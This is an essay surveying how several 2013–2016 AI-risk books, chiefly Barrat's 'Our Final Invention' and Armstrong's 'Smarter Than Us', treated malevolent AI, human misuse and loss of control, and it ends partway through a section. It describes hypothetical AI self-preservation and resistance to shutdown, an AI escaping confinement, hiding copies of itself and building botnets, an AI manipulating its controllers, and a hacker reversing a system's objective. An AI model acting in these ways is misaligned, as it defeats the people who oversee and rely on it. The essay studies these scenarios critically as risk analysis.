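# Malevolent AI and human misuse in lesser-read AI risk books, 2013–2016

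## What are these books, and what did they mean by malevolent AI and misuse?

Several books published between 2013 and 2016 warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could one day do people great harm, or even wipe them out. The best known is *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which was dense but still became a *New York Times* best-seller, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015). Four others, published within about a year of it, had fewer readers: James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*, Roman Yampolskiy's *Artificial Superintelligence* and Calum Chace's *Surviving AI*.

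Much of this writing is about machines that cause harm nobody intended. Some of it covers deliberate harm, either from AI that someone builds to hurt people or from ordinary working AI that someone uses to hurt them.

### The books and their authors

*Our Final Invention*, a book for general readers by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, was published by Thomas Dunne Books on 1 October 2013 (336 pages; Kirkus Reviews, 2013). In the first chapter, Barrat argues that AI could drive humanity to extinction, and probably will unless people start preparing with great care. In Smithsonian magazine's interview *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, he said he came to the subject in 2000 while making a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks were hopeful about intelligent machines, but the novelist Arthur C. Clarke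 expected a struggle that people would lose. When the magazine asked what was new in the book, Barrat named a different argument, that people will also misuse AI in the years before it reaches human level.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician, was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that studied how to make smarter-than-human machines safe, commissioned his *Smarter Than Us* (Armstrong, 2014) and released it in February 2014. At 51 pages in Apple's listing, it is closer to a pamphlet than a book, and MIRI let buyers name their own price, including nothing. It is written for newcomers. According to MIRI's summary, its thesis is that people steer the future because they are the cleverest species, and that they will cede that control to any machine that outthinks them. Much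 of the text deals with a further difficulty, noted in the book's Goodreads description, that a computer does what people say and not necessarily what they mean.

Roman Yampolskiy came from computer security. He was a tenured computer scientist at the University of Louisville and, according to the World Economic Forum's *Roman V. Yampolskiy*, the founding director of its Cyber Security Lab. His *Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Chapman and Hall/CRC in June 2015, has ten chapters and about 200 pages. Routledge's *Artificial Superintelligence* page lists its readers as AI researchers, students, security researchers, futurists and philosophers. Yampolskiy treats controlling very capable machines as a safety engineering problem, with tests and secure confinement, and a heading in the last chapter calls machine ethics "a wrong approach". A blogger who signs as Peter (2015) called the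 book strange and found only occasional attempts to separate the important ideas from the jokes.

Three Cs published Calum Chace's *Surviving AI* in July 2015. Chace spent thirty years in business as a marketer, strategy consultant and chief executive, and had previously co-written a business best-seller, *The Internet Startup Bible* (2000), and published a novel about a conscious machine. The length of *Surviving AI* depends on the edition. A bookseller lists the paperback of Chace (2015) at 304 pages, and one reader counts 208. In a passage that a reader quotes, Chace addresses both newcomers and people who already know the debate. His synopsis describes two upheavals, the economic singularity, when machines do most paid work better or more cheaply than people, and the technological singularity, when machines become far cleverer than any person. Either could turn out very well or very badly.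 Other surveys of that year also dealt with work and wealth, including Jerry Kaplan's *Humans Need Not Apply*, which Gilbey (2015) reviewed for *Times Higher Education*.

These authors belonged to a small circle. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn endorsed both Barrat's book and Chace's, and Chace endorsed Yampolskiy's. MIRI's director praised Barrat's book, and Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute were almost alone in working on the problem. Agreement among the books is therefore weaker evidence than if the four authors had reached their views independently.

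### How few readers?

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) has by far the most ratings on Goodreads. *Our Final Invention* (Barrat, 2013) is a distant second, and *Artificial Superintelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2015) has very few.

| Book | Ratings on Goodreads | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | 21,628 | August 2026 |
| *Our Final Invention* | 3,927 | February 2026 |
| *Surviving AI* | 608 | February 2026 |
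| *Smarter Than Us* | 395 | September 2025 |
| *Artificial Superintelligence* | 20 | May 2026 |

This measure is rough because people who download a free ebook or consult a specialist volume in a university library may never rate it on a website. Sales figures would be better, but the closest figure for Barrat's *Our Final Invention* is a first printing of 25,000 copies, reported in a book-trade note on the book's Litsy page, and some of those copies may not have sold.

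Yampolskiy's book has twenty ratings, but Academic Influence's *Roman Yampolskiy* lists 76 citations for it. His short paper on how AI becomes dangerous was cited more, with 116 citations when researchers assembled *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks that earlier authors had described. That was the fifth most among the documents they had identified, and they used the paper as the starting point for their own classification of causes.

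Barrat's *Our Final Invention* is "lesser-read" only by comparison with Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; Armstrong and Yampolskiy had far smaller general audiences. On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". The same day he called *Our Final Invention* "also worth reading", in a message that Filmlifestyle reproduces. Business Insider's *11 books Elon Musk thinks everyone should read* includes both. A British publisher reissued Barrat's book with a new preface ten years after it first appeared.

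Format and publisher probably explain part of the gap. In *Smarter Than Us is out*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant wrote that there was no plan for a paper edition of Armstrong's book, and pointed out that *Superintelligence* would soon appear in hardback with the word "Oxford" on it.

### The years 2013 to 2016

News reports of the period often described governments using software against people and machines. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the agency's mass collection of telephone and internet data. In 2010 security researchers had discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. A coalition of organisations had also begun the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which sought to prohibit weapons that select and fire on targets without human approval. The celebrity warnings,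 including Musk's tweet, were about AI itself. The physicist Stephen Hawking said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", a remark the American Academy of Actuaries later quoted. Writers in these years could therefore draw on fears about what states and criminals do with software and fears about what very clever software might do by itself, and they did not always distinguish between the two.

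### A few terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than people at nearly all such tasks. The usual argument for how the first would lead to the second is the *intelligence explosion*, which the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965 and Barrat quotes in a passage reprinted by Gizmodo. Good imagines a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, which is the source of Barrat's title.

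Brian Clegg, a science writer who reviewed Bostrom on Goodreads, doubted this argument. He suspected that none of the million cleverest people alive could design a powerful computer down to its components, so high intelligence alone need not bring this skill. Good's definition avoids the objection only by assuming the hardest part, that the machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including chip design. The definition also leaves open how quickly each improvement would follow the last, which matters a great deal for misuse. The outcome of a sudden explosion would depend on the first system and whoever controls it, if anyone does, whereas a slow climb would give many people, including criminals, years to use machines that are powerful but still obedient.

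*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend, whether or not those goals are good.

### Four ways to lose the power

Suppose an AI system manages a region's power grid. It decides from minute to minute which power stations run, where the current flows and, when supply runs short, which districts lose power.

One winter the operators tell the system to keep the transmission lines from overloading, and it does so by cutting power to the same hospital district every evening. Because nobody wanted this outcome, it counts as an *accident*, however many people die. The term covers both plain bugs and badly specified goals.

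*Malevolent AI*, in the strict sense, is a system that somebody built or altered on purpose to harm people. For example, a hostile state might write grid software designed from the start to keep as many homes as possible without power for as long as possible, then get it into the control room under a false name.

*Misuse* is a person's use of a working AI system to harm others. For example, a thief with a stolen password could command the operators' own system to shut down a city until the city pays. The thief needs no special software.

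Misuse can also happen without a break-in. For example, the government that lawfully owns the grid could order the system to cut off a province that voted against it. Its access would be authorized, and the system would work exactly as its owner intended. Both the thief and this government are *bad actors*, a term for any person, group, company or government that wants to use AI to harm or dominate others.

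The boundary between misuse and malevolent AI depends on whether an intruder changes the system's goal or only gives it commands. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, gives the example of a system that searches for a cure for cancer. A hacker reverses one sign in the formula it uses to score its results, and the system tries to maximise the number of cases. An intruder who made the same change to a power grid's control system, so that it scored each blackout as a success, would make the system itself malevolent, and it would remain dangerous after the intruder left. If the intruder only typed in commands, that would be misuse, and the operators could fix the problem by changing the password.

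I keep these cases apart because the defences differ.

 

Careful specification and testing reduce accidents, and good security keeps thieves out, but neither stops a lawful owner from giving harmful orders. Alignment makes those orders more effective, since a well-aligned system running a power grid would black out a province on command more reliably than a faulty one. Someone who writes software to cause blackouts will leave out the safeguards altogether. Yampolskiy divides the dangers differently, sorting systems into eight categories by cause and by whether the problem began before or after deployment. This puts a hacker and an owner who gives harmful orders in the same category.

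### A loose word

Writers of the period often used "malevolent" for machines that bear nobody any ill will. In the first chapter of *Our Final Invention*, however, Barrat applies the word to the film computers HAL 9000 and Skynet, and warns against expecting real machines to share their hatred. He points out that farmers plough up the dens of field mice without hating them, and writes that "Superintelligent AI won't have to hate us to destroy us." The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at MIRI, who said that the AI neither loves nor hates you, but you consist of atoms that it can use for something else. Aaronson also discusses this aphorism in *Book Review*. Even so, Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that machines without ethics would be "super-intelligent psychopaths", which makes an indifferent system sound like a cruel person. Armstrong (2014), in *Your essential guide to the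 rise of the intelligent machines*, also steered readers away from the film monster, observing that the Terminator is strong, armoured and implacable but lacks extreme intelligence, the one trait worth worrying about.

Yampolskiy's usage is the more confusing, because he cared most about deliberate harm. He presents the *Taxonomy* as a classification of the pathways to "malevolent AI", but these include programming errors, misheard commands and a cosmic ray that flips a single bit in memory, so the word there means little more than "dangerous". In *Unethical Research* (2016), he and Federico Pistono even use it for the work of designers who are ill-informed and mean no harm. When Yampolskiy means only deliberate harm, he usually adds "on purpose" or "by design". He also has a separate term, *hazardous intelligent software*, for malicious programs such as viruses once they acquire the abilities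 of real AI. Readers therefore need the context to tell whether a claim of his about malevolent AI concerns deliberate harm, like the hostile state's blackout software, or an accident, like the hospital district's bad luck.

Even in the strict sense, people can disagree about which AIs are malevolent. Yampolskiy counts robot soldiers, drones and cyber weapons as the main kinds of purposely dangerous machine, although the armies that buy them would call them defence. He also imagines one AI built by the Islamic State to enforce its law and another built by the West to enforce liberal democracy. Each would work as its makers intended but look malevolent to the other side. He considers distinguishing a malevolent AI from a merely more effective weapon an important problem for AI safety research, but he left it unsolved.

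## What did James Barrat's Our Final Invention say about criminals, spies and armies?

In *Our Final Invention*, Barrat argues that criminals, intelligence agencies and armies will use AI to do harm while machines are still less capable than people. He argues that once machines match people and begin to improve themselves, they will be dangerous regardless of who owns them or what the owner wants.

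By Barrat's own account, only the misuse stage was new. In the same Smithsonian magazine interview, he credited the computer scientist Bill Joy and MIRI with the older warning about machines smarter than people. This was slightly unfair to Joy, whose best-known essay, published in 2000, also warned that small groups could use new technologies for mass destruction. But Barrat put both dangers on one short timeline. He told the magazine that half a dozen companies and nations might have computers rivalling human intelligence in as little as a decade, and in Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017) he guessed about 2030, possibly 2025. The period of misuse would therefore last between ten and twenty years. He expected "A.I.-related mistakes and criminal applications" in that time, which includes accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

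In a passage readers copied onto Goodreads' *Our Final Invention Quotes*, Barrat calls AI a dual-use technology, like nuclear fission, which can light cities or incinerate them. He compares the state of AI to that of fission in the 1930s. A library's catalogue entry for Barrat lists "The cyber ecosystem" as the fifteenth of sixteen chapters. Macmillan Speakers, his publisher's lecture agency, divides the book's risks into an "intelligence arms race" and annihilation by superintelligent machines.

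### Spies and soldiers

Barrat's example of a trusted institution misusing AI is the National Security Agency (NSA), whose mass surveillance Snowden had exposed. He told Smithsonian magazine that the agency had built sophisticated data-mining tools and used them on the records of millions of phone calls and on the entire internet, including all email. He thought the agency, whose job was to protect the Constitution, had found the power of these tools too tempting. The book went on sale less than four months after Snowden's first disclosures, so this example may come more from Barrat's interviews than from the book.

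The NSA resembles the government that lawfully owns a power grid and turns it on its own citizens, though it is less clear that AI was the problem. Critics objected mainly to the collection of the records and to the secret legal orders behind it, and Barrat's remark about all email overstates what Snowden's documents showed. Data mining made it worth collecting all the call records, because software can sort millions of them into a map of who knows whom, while no staff could read that many. In 2017 Barrat extended the complaint to companies that develop AI in secret. He told Mountain Beltway that one of them had helped the NSA spy on Americans.

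Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that 56 nations were developing battlefield robots, and that the aim was to make robots and drones that kill without human supervision. The figure does not show how many nations were close to building a machine that chooses its own targets. He thought that only rich countries would be able to afford such machines at first, and that they would use them against human soldiers from poor countries.

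He also described the dispute over these weapons. Supporters argued that robots would be less emotional, more disciplined and better at targeting than human operators. Opponents pointed to the civilians already killed by drones. Barrat asked whether the maker, the user or nobody would be blamed when a robot kills. At least from its targets' point of view, a robot built to kill is closer to malevolent AI than to misuse.

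Barrat thought military money also did less obvious harm. Many AI researchers win contracts from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, and in his account they avoid raising issues they consider political. Ronald Bailey writes in his review for Reason, *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, that much of the research DARPA funds aims to produce weaponised AI, apparently following the book.

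DARPA's record is more mixed than that. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick 2015), an article in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, lists several of the agency's public contests. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert, and no team finished. A Stanford team won $2 million the next year. In March 2014 DARPA invited entries for a contest between fully automated systems that analyse the security of software. A driverless vehicle can carry ammunition or commuters, and a program that finds a flaw in software can help someone repair it or exploit it. We can therefore infer little about a technology's eventual use from DARPA's funding of it.

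Funding research does not guarantee the army control of the results either. Google bought the team that led DARPA's robotics contest, and the team then stopped taking the agency's money. In 2017, Barrat told Mountain Beltway that the best programmers had gone to companies such as Google and Amazon, but that the military had plenty of money and would still develop "dangerous weapons and intelligent malware".

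### Stuxnet and the price of an attack

The clearest statement about misuse in the book's own words concerns Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz. According to Schoenfeld's *Hacking the Ayatollahs*, American and Israeli intelligence agencies designed it under the code name Olympic Games. In early 2010 international inspectors noticed that the plant's centrifuges were breaking down unusually fast, but they didn't know why. Iran had to replace about 1,000 of them. An article in Scientific American called the worm a "dispiriting blueprint" for a rogue state or terrorist group.

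Barrat wrote that Stuxnet had lowered the cost of a terrorist attack on the American electrical grid "to about a million dollars", according to a quotation a reader posted on Goodreads. The quotation does not include his basis for the figure. Presumably the idea is that two governments had paid for the difficult research, the worm had then escaped for anyone to study, and a later attacker would need to pay only for changes. If so, the example connects armies with criminals, because others can cheaply adapt a weapon that a state builds for one target.

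*Cyberterrorism After Stuxnet*, a monograph from the US Army War College, disputes the conclusion. Terrorists have plenty of motive and opportunity and at least modest means, yet no major cyberattack had happened. The monograph's explanation is that such attacks take more resources than they are worth to terrorists, and that Stuxnet had not changed this. Barrat's figure of a million dollars could be correct and still not matter much, since a group with that much money can also buy explosives, which are more reliable and more frightening. An attacker would also need new expertise to turn Stuxnet against a power grid, because its makers fitted it to the control equipment of one plant.

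The monograph leaves room for attacks in the long run if costs fall, and AI is an obvious way to lower them. Software that could study an unfamiliar control system and write its own attack would replace the experts whom a terrorist group cannot hire. Stuxnet could not do this because it followed instructions that people had written in advance, and Eshelman and Derrick say only that it might meet some of the requirements of "dangerous autonomous pseudo-intelligence". Barrat seems to have accepted the distinction, since he told Mountain Beltway in 2017 that intelligent malware was still on its way. His Stuxnet example is therefore good evidence that states will attack machinery with software, but weaker evidence about what criminals will do with AI. He does not describe a particular criminal application in either of these two interviews. Even so, the passage led the blogger who interviewed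 him in 2017 to think of stockpiling food.

### The machine that nobody has to misuse

Barrat bases his account of the later danger on Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher who argued that almost any goal gives a capable machine the same few "drives". A machine built to play chess, for example, cannot win if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to acquire more computing power, possibly by taking other people's property, because that would help it win. In a passage on Goodreads, Barrat explains that the machine protects itself because it cannot fulfil its goal if it is "dead", not because it values its own survival.

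Barrat tells the story of the Busy Child, a superintelligent machine that escapes from the computer where its makers confined it. Once free, it hides copies of itself on rented computers. To ward off attackers, it also assembles botnets, networks of hijacked machines that are a standard tool of online criminals.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, attacked Omohundro's argument about drives in an essay for The New Yorker, which the Oxford Martin School republished. He called it glib to presume that a robot clever enough for chess might also want to build a spaceship, and noted that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had never tried to acquire resources. Deep Blue is a weak test because it could model only the chessboard, and Omohundro's argument applies to machines that can predict events such as being unplugged. Marcus added that a machine's goals might change as it became cleverer, and that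 nobody could dismiss the risk once computers could reprogram themselves. His objection does show that Barrat needs to say how capable a machine must be before the drives appear.

The blogger Peter, reviewing the book in February 2014, thought its weakest claim was that a machine of human-level intelligence might become superintelligent within hours. He wrote that many people who had worked on such machines considered this too improbable to deserve much attention, and that Barrat gave them no reason to reconsider. Peter wanted Barrat to say more about the possibility that the change would take years. If it did, Barrat's two stages would overlap, and misuse would be most dangerous just when Barrat expects the machines themselves to become the problem.

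### Does weaponised AI make loss of control more likely?

Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that people would weaponise each generation of AI, and that the weapons would eventually turn against us. He treats misuse and loss of control as parts of one process, but either could happen alone. For example, a gang could black out a city using AI far short of superintelligence, and a laboratory that had never taken a military contract could lose control of a chess-playing AI.

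The book does offer one good reason to connect them, which is that rivals will hurry. In a passage quoted on Goodreads, Barrat repeats the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's comparison of the race for superintelligence to mutually assured destruction, the Cold War arrangement in which each side could annihilate the other. In both cases researchers work secretly on something catastrophic, but Barrat thinks the AI race lacks the "commonsense brakes". Nobody knows who is ahead, so everyone assumes that someone else is, and whoever wins will be the first to encounter the Busy Child.

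I. J. Good's 1965 paper describing the intelligence explosion opened by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. According to *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from Barrat's book, Good wrote a biographical note for an award in 1998 in which he suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He believed that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. The note states this opinion briefly and does not argue for it. But competition could have this effect, since a government that fears a rival has less time for testing, and secrecy keeps out people who might have found faults.

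Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that profit was the main motive for the AI race, since a virtual human brain at the price of a computer would be the most lucrative commodity in history. Companies would therefore keep racing even if every army gave up AI. Armies are unusually hard to stop, because a parliament that can force companies to accept inspections has no power to open another country's weapons laboratories. Barrat doubted that the Pentagon would open its own to China or Israel. Reason reports that he also rejected Joy's proposal to abandon whole fields of research, because a ban on open research would drive the work to rogue regimes and criminal organisations.

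Another possible connection is that a military machine already has weapons when it fails. This matters most when the machine is mediocre. A flawed system of modest intelligence could never gain control of a missile base by itself, but it could kill many people if a general had already put it in charge of one. Arming a superintelligent machine makes less difference if Omohundro is right, because a superintelligent chess player would seek resources as much as a superintelligent missile system would, and by assumption it would be capable of getting weapons for itself. Military use therefore makes smaller and earlier losses of control more likely, and these fall somewhere between Barrat's two stages.

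Misuse might even make the larger disaster less likely. Barrat blamed inaction partly on normalcy bias, people's tendency to assume that what has never happened never will. A frightening attack with AI could overcome that bias before machines became uncontrollable. This is compatible with his favourite comparison, nuclear fission. He told Mountain Beltway that people had hoped for free energy from fission, made bombs from it instead and then kept a gun to their own heads for fifty years. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Berke, 2016), a review essay for the US Air Force's *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, draws the opposite lesson from nuclear weapons, arguing that deliberate cooperation, safeguards and the limits of the technology averted the predicted catastrophes. Fission is a better model for misuse than for a runaway machine, because a warhead has no goals and someone has to launch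 it.

### The argument with Ray Kurzweil

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whom Barrat interviewed twice, expected no such conflict because he thought people and machines would merge. Implants would first make people cleverer, and later people would move their minds into computers. Superintelligence would then be at least partly human, which in theory would make it safe. Nikola Danaylov, a podcaster who interviewed Barrat when the book came out, called it the most thorough reply yet to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (Danaylov, 2013, *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*). Barrat and Kurzweil differed less about timing, and in 2017 Barrat agreed that human-level machines might arrive around 2030.

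Barrat told Smithsonian magazine that people are not reliably safe, so superintelligent people probably would not be either. He said nobody knows what happens to a person's ethics when their intelligence increases. He added that people have a biological basis for aggression that machines lack, and that superintelligence "could very well be an aggression multiplier".

The last step is speculative, because if nobody knows what greater intelligence does to ethics, it might multiply patience or sympathy instead. But Barrat can answer Kurzweil without it. Kurzweil's argument works only if human origins make superintelligence reliably safe, and one enhanced person with bad intentions is enough to refute that. An enhanced dictator might also bear ill will toward enemies, unlike Barrat's Busy Child, which kills people without hating them.

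Kurzweil could answer that many people would become cleverer together and restrain one another, as they do now, but that depends on how widely the implants spread. Reason reports Barrat's further objection that many people will resist enhancement and that an independent superintelligence will arrive before the merger can happen. Bailey treats this as a problem for Kurzweil's timetable. Widespread refusal would also weaken mutual restraint, because fewer people would be able to stop an enhanced person who turned on the rest.

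Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes who reviewed Barrat's book for Scientific American's blog network, wrote that Kurzweil acknowledged the risks but in a "dangerously optimistic" tone. Berke, who reviewed Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* alongside Barrat's book, found that Kurzweil recognised that states had competitive reasons to build AI but expected AI only to help people.

### What the reviewers noticed

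Most reviewers focused more on runaway AI than on misuse. Baum disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to MIRI. He compared the book's central idea to stories about a genie who grants wishes too literally. He did not mention surveillance or crime, but he reported that Barrat discusses at length the economic and military pressures behind AI, and he traced the risk to the people who design AI and those who pay them.

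Baum's main complaint about Barrat's book was that only about half a chapter dealt with solutions. Baum was more hopeful that people could redirect the economic and military pressures, reasoning that nobody has an interest in destroying humanity. That is a good argument about the Busy Child, which would kill its makers along with everyone else, but it doesn't apply to misuse, because a thief who blacks out a city for ransom expects to gain from it.

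Marcus's essay, as the Oxford Martin School reproduces it, is mainly about machines competing with people for resources. Near the end he turns to a present danger, the collection of personal data for algorithms that make predictions about people. Vaibhav Garg, a risk specialist, told him that people cannot tell when someone is collecting their data or make sure that it is correct. Barrat makes a similar complaint about the NSA, but Marcus took his from Garg. Peter's review of Barrat's book deals only with the runaway machine.

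Berke paid the most attention to the builders. In her reading, Barrat asks who will want to build an AI and what their motives reveal about the goals they will give it, and he draws sinister conclusions from Google's secrecy, DARPA's funding and the problems that interest defence contractors and foreign governments. She mentions the possibility that adversaries' goals will shape a superintelligent machine. Building such goals into the machine is deliberate harm, but it differs from the misuse Barrat described to Smithsonian, which involves what people do with weaker machines before then. Berke also thought the difficulty of securing digital tools was clear without a doomsday scenario.

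Matt Miller's Washington Post column *Artificial intelligence* (2013), which drew on an interview with Barrat, was the most explicit about armies. Miller wrote that military uses guaranteed a new arms race and that the Pentagon and China had quietly begun one. He noted that the military was already debating whether drones should be able to kill without a human decision. He asked President Obama to appoint a commission on AI. His main worry, though, was machines "that evolve beyond our ability to control or understand".

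Bailey compared Barrat's prediction to Skynet, the defence system in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. Skynet combines weaponised AI and loss of control in one machine, but it is also the film villain Barrat had told readers not to expect.

In a journal for the armed forces, Eshelman and Derrick quote Barrat at length on the Busy Child rather than on spies and armies, though officers might have been the natural audience for those warnings. They thought that US Cyber Command, which defends the Pentagon's networks, was already fixated on human hackers, hostile states and terrorist groups, and they wanted the Pentagon to study software that pursues its own goals.

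## If nobody can instruct an AI reliably, do its owner's motives matter?

Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* contains reasoning that would justify worrying more about the software than about the hackers. If nobody can get a very capable AI to do what they want, it hardly matters whether the person giving the orders has good or bad motives, because they won't get the result they asked for either way.

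Armstrong uses "AI" to mean a machine with human-level intelligence, as he explains in an extract readers copied onto Goodreads' *Smarter Than Us Quotes*. He argues that such machines are plausible, that they could become extremely powerful, and that programming them safely requires solving many problems in ethics and mathematics. He considers current expertise far from adequate.

### From intelligence to lost value

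The argument begins with power, which Armstrong illustrates in his 2014 article on intelligent machines by comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is not much bigger than a chimpanzee's, yet there are several billion people, with developed industry, and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

Armstrong defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, so a more intelligent agent is more powerful almost by definition. He also makes the bolder claim that a machine with superhuman ability in any one of three areas (social skill, technological development or economics) would quite likely come to dominate the world, and that a machine that reached the human level would soon pass it. This argument skips some steps, since a superhuman inventor would still need people to build the inventions, and a superhuman trader would need courts to enforce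 contracts. Social ability is probably his strongest case, because a persuasive machine could get people to do the building. A. Heller, who reviewed Armstrong's book on Goodreads in 2024, found it too short to argue convincingly for such bold conclusions but still thought them intuitively plausible.

Giving an AI instructions is difficult. Armstrong writes that human brains are good at understanding other humans but terrible at the precise thinking that a computer needs. Even the best software has about one error in every ten thousand lines. One reader describes his example of ordering an AI to fetch a person from a burning building, which requires someone to define a person in terms of limbs, body parts and so on. If the definition is careless, the AI might bring out a corpse and treat the task as complete.

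A bug makes the machine depart from its instructions, and better engineering can remove it. A bad definition is a different problem, as in the burning building, where the machine follows its instructions perfectly but somebody asked for the wrong thing.

A long enough list of conditions might be enough to specify a single rescue, but Armstrong doubts that anyone can write such a list for human life as a whole. Philosophers have tried for thousands of years to define an ideal world and still disagree. He concludes that programming a safe AI seems to require solving "nearly all of moral philosophy". He also thinks the AI would have to be much more moral than a person, because it would have more power than anyone ever has.

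Correctly describing most of what people care about may not help. In the example from the book's blurb, programmers describe everything except consciousness. They would get roughly 0% of the value they hoped for, rather than the 99% they might expect, because the machine could fill the future with cheerful-looking activity that nobody experiences.

How much is lost by leaving out one part of a good future depends on how the parts combine. If a hundred equal parts are added together, leaving one out loses 1% of the value, but if they are multiplied, a single zero makes the total zero. Consciousness does seem to multiply the rest, since joy is worth nothing without anybody to feel it. Humour probably doesn't, because a future with everything except jokes would be a sad loss but nowhere near a total one. The blurb's claim is limited to "some cases", which seems right.

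### The Terminator and the small program

Armstrong opens the book with a short story in which a Terminator meets a small computer program. The program promises to help the Terminator conquer the planet, and the Terminator connects it to the internet.

The program has none of the Terminator's strength or armour, only its ability to work out what the Terminator wants to hear. Once the program is online, the Terminator has no way to hold it to its promise. A human villain who relied on such a machine would likewise be trusting an ally that he could neither predict nor punish, and that no longer needed him. In another extract on Goodreads, Armstrong warns that an AI will eventually be able to predict any move people make, and could spend a lot of effort manipulating those who have "control" over it (the quotation marks are his).

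But the villain's motives have some effect on the story. The Terminator makes the connection because it wants to conquer the planet. The program would have had to offer a librarian something else, perhaps a cure for a sick child, and a sufficiently clever program would presumably have found the right offer. Still, someone who hopes to dominate the world has more to gain than most people from releasing an untested machine, and less reason to ask for a second opinion. Even an owner who cannot control the outcome can therefore make a disaster more likely.

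### What follows for a tyrant?

Armstrong's premises are that nobody can reliably make a very capable AI do what they intend, and that a tyrant is no better at this than anyone else. It follows that a tyrant who builds or seizes such a machine will not get the empire he wants, and the result may be as bad for him and everyone else as if a well-meaning charity had built it. People should therefore work out how to control these machines before arguing about who should control them.

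None of the extracts on Goodreads puts the argument in quite this form, but the premises are Armstrong's, and they do imply that the tyrant will fail. The last step needs more support. Deciding who may give an AI orders is pointless while nobody can make it follow them, but it does not follow that the discussion should wait until researchers learn how to control the machines. Once they do, the tyrant's orders will start to work, and a world that has postponed the question of who gives the orders will have to answer it in a hurry.

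Armstrong does mention people who control AI. In the extract about the three skills, he predicts that the world will come to be "dominated by AIs or AI-empowered humans". People can gain power from an AI only if it does roughly what they ask, and in that case their motives matter a great deal. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses this possibility at greater length, in its account of a project that gains decisive power. André, who reviewed Armstrong's book in German on Goodreads in 2022, reports that it also predicts a growing social split between people who can use AI for their own ends and everybody else, which again assumes that AI does roughly what some people ask.

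### Ben Goertzel's objection

The idea that safe AI depends on moral philosophy drew criticism almost immediately. Ben Goertzel chaired an AGI company called Novamente and had founded a series of AGI conferences, according to Muehlhauser and Goertzel's *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012). He took the risks of technology seriously. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute later called MIRI, listed among their points of agreement that humanity was on a risky course.

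Goertzel reviewed Armstrong's book in "Saving the World with Analytical Philosophy", published in *H+ Magazine* on 28 February 2014, eleven days after MIRI's *New eBook* (2014) announced the book's release. A commenter copied parts of the review under *GO FAI a Kite!* (2014), a blog post that dismissed both of AI's rival schools as con artists. Goertzel thought the booklet elegant and worth reading, but found some of its core ideas "highly unrealistic". He identified Armstrong with MIRI's approach, which was to work out how to build superintelligent machines that would provably be friendly to people and would stay friendly while they improved themselves. Goertzel wrote "I really doubt it!" in response to what seemed to be Armstrong's serious belief that formalising human values was likely to save the world.

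Armstrong replied in the review's comments with a more modest view than the one Goertzel had attributed to him. He expected formal methods to break the problem into parts, such as keeping an AI's goals stable, reducing its impact on the world and giving it correct models of fuzzy concepts like "human being". Researchers could then solve some of these parts, at least partially, and would know what gaps remained. They could also use the methods to expose hidden assumptions in other people's proposals and discard the naive ones. Goertzel added an answer to the end of his review. Armstrong replied wearily that he would eventually have to address it, though he had already done so several times.

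The reply is a persuasive defence of philosophy, since a person can doubt that philosophy will save the world and still want to know which assumptions a proposed safeguard depends on. But the book required solving nearly all of moral philosophy, and partial solutions with a list of remaining holes fall well short of that. Either they would make AI much safer, in which case the book's requirement was too strong, or they wouldn't, and Goertzel had reason to doubt the programme.

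Goertzel made his own alternative clearer the following year. In an essay published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he listed roughly human-like goals for machines based on OpenCog, an AGI design. He thought a formula might capture novelty, but suspected that ordinary language would work best for most goals. He argued that language is ambiguous, but so are human values. In *Getting Human-Like Values into Advanced OpenCog AGIs* (2015), he speculated further about how such a machine might learn those values. He acknowledged that OpenCog was only partly built and that nobody could be certain how well a finished version would work.

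People instruct today's language models in ordinary language, which looks more like Goertzel's picture than Armstrong's. But a dictator can also give orders in plain English, and Armstrong wanted solutions general enough to add easily to any AI design, including a dictator's.

### Obedient without being good

Much of Armstrong's argument is about making an AI that is safe for everybody. A tyrant needs less, because he only wants an AI that obeys him.

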